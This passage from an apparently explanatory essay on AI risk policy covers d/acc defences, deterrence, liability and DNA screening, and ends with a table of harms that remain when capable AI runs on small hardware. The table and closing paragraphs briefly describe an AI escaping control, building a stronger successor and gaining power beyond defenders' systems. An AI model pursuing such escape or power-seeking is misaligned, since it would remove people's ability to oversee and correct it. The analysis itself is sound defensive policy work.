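Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative in 2023 called "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive and decentralised, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that make attacks harder without giving a central authority control over everyone. Examples are air filtration, cheap tests for infections, and software that a computer can prove free of certain flaws. Households and companies can adopt these without anyone having to decide who may own a powerful computer.

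Such defences work regardless of what the attacker's AI runs on, so they pass the test wherever they exist. The weakness of d/acc is that a good defence may not exist for every attack, or may take longer to invent than the attack. Defences also need funding, and the person who pays may not be the one who benefits most. A building's owner pays the whole cost of cleaning its air, while much of the benefit goes to people whom its visitors would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Decentralised defence may therefore need public money or building rules, neither of which requires watching anyone.

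### Deterrence and liability

States can deter each other from building dangerous AI by threatening to sabotage the data centres that train it, because data centres are expensive and easy to find. This threat loses most of its deterrent effect as the hardware needed shrinks towards a gaming PC, which is cheap and easy to hide. States can still threaten to retaliate for an attack if they can work out who was responsible.

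Most criminals who want money fear prison, so ordinary punishment reduces fraud and extortion even when the tools are free. It does little against someone who expects to die in an attack or wants civilisation to collapse. It also can't deter a careful owner who wrongly believes their AI is safe.

Liability, which makes companies pay for harm they cause, works best when the company can afford the damages. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. But a company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $100,000, and it may not spend much on safety. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, although no insurer could pay $10 trillion.

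However, an attacker who does not fear punishment still has to deal with people who do. The American screening policy threatens DNA suppliers with the loss of customers and institutions such as universities with the loss of funding. It restrains an attacker only through these suppliers and institutions, so it fails if the attacker can buy from someone outside the rules.

### Which harms remain

Several imperfect measures can together reduce risk as much as very thorough oversight. In the earlier example of a million owners, the yearly risk of a disaster was 63%. If screening, laboratory controls and outbreak defences each stopped 80% of the attempts that reached them, only 0.8% would succeed, and the yearly risk would fall to 0.8%. Perfect oversight of 99% of the owners would instead reduce the risk to 1%. This assumes that the three measures fail independently, but a skilled attacker, or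 one with very good AI, might get past all of them for the same reason.

| Harm | What still works against a gaming PC | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking software that updates itself | Finding flaws first and patching quickly | Computers in the days before a patch arrives |
| Hacking old control systems | Replacing them, disconnecting them from the internet, planning for recovery | Systems that nobody replaces or disconnects |
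| A known pathogen built from ordered DNA | Screening and laboratory controls, then outbreak defences | Unscreened suppliers, short fragments, older benchtop machines |
| A new pathogen from a scientist with a laboratory | Mostly outbreak defences | People infected in the first weeks, and everyone if the disease is contagious enough |
| An AI that escapes control or builds a stronger one | Security of the networks, money and laboratories it would try to use | Most of the risk, if a small machine is enough |

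A scientist with a laboratory is the hardest human attacker to stop, because screening may miss a new sequence and laboratory controls are meant to let qualified people in. But there are far fewer such scientists than owners of gaming PCs. Closer supervision of the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens would address this risk much more directly than oversight of everyone's computer.

An AI that improves itself on ordinary hardware faces no comparable bottleneck. Limits on large clusters and on AI research could delay such an AI, and good defences would make it harder for it to gain power. If it still became much more capable than the defenders' systems, patches and screening designed to stop human attackers might not stop it.
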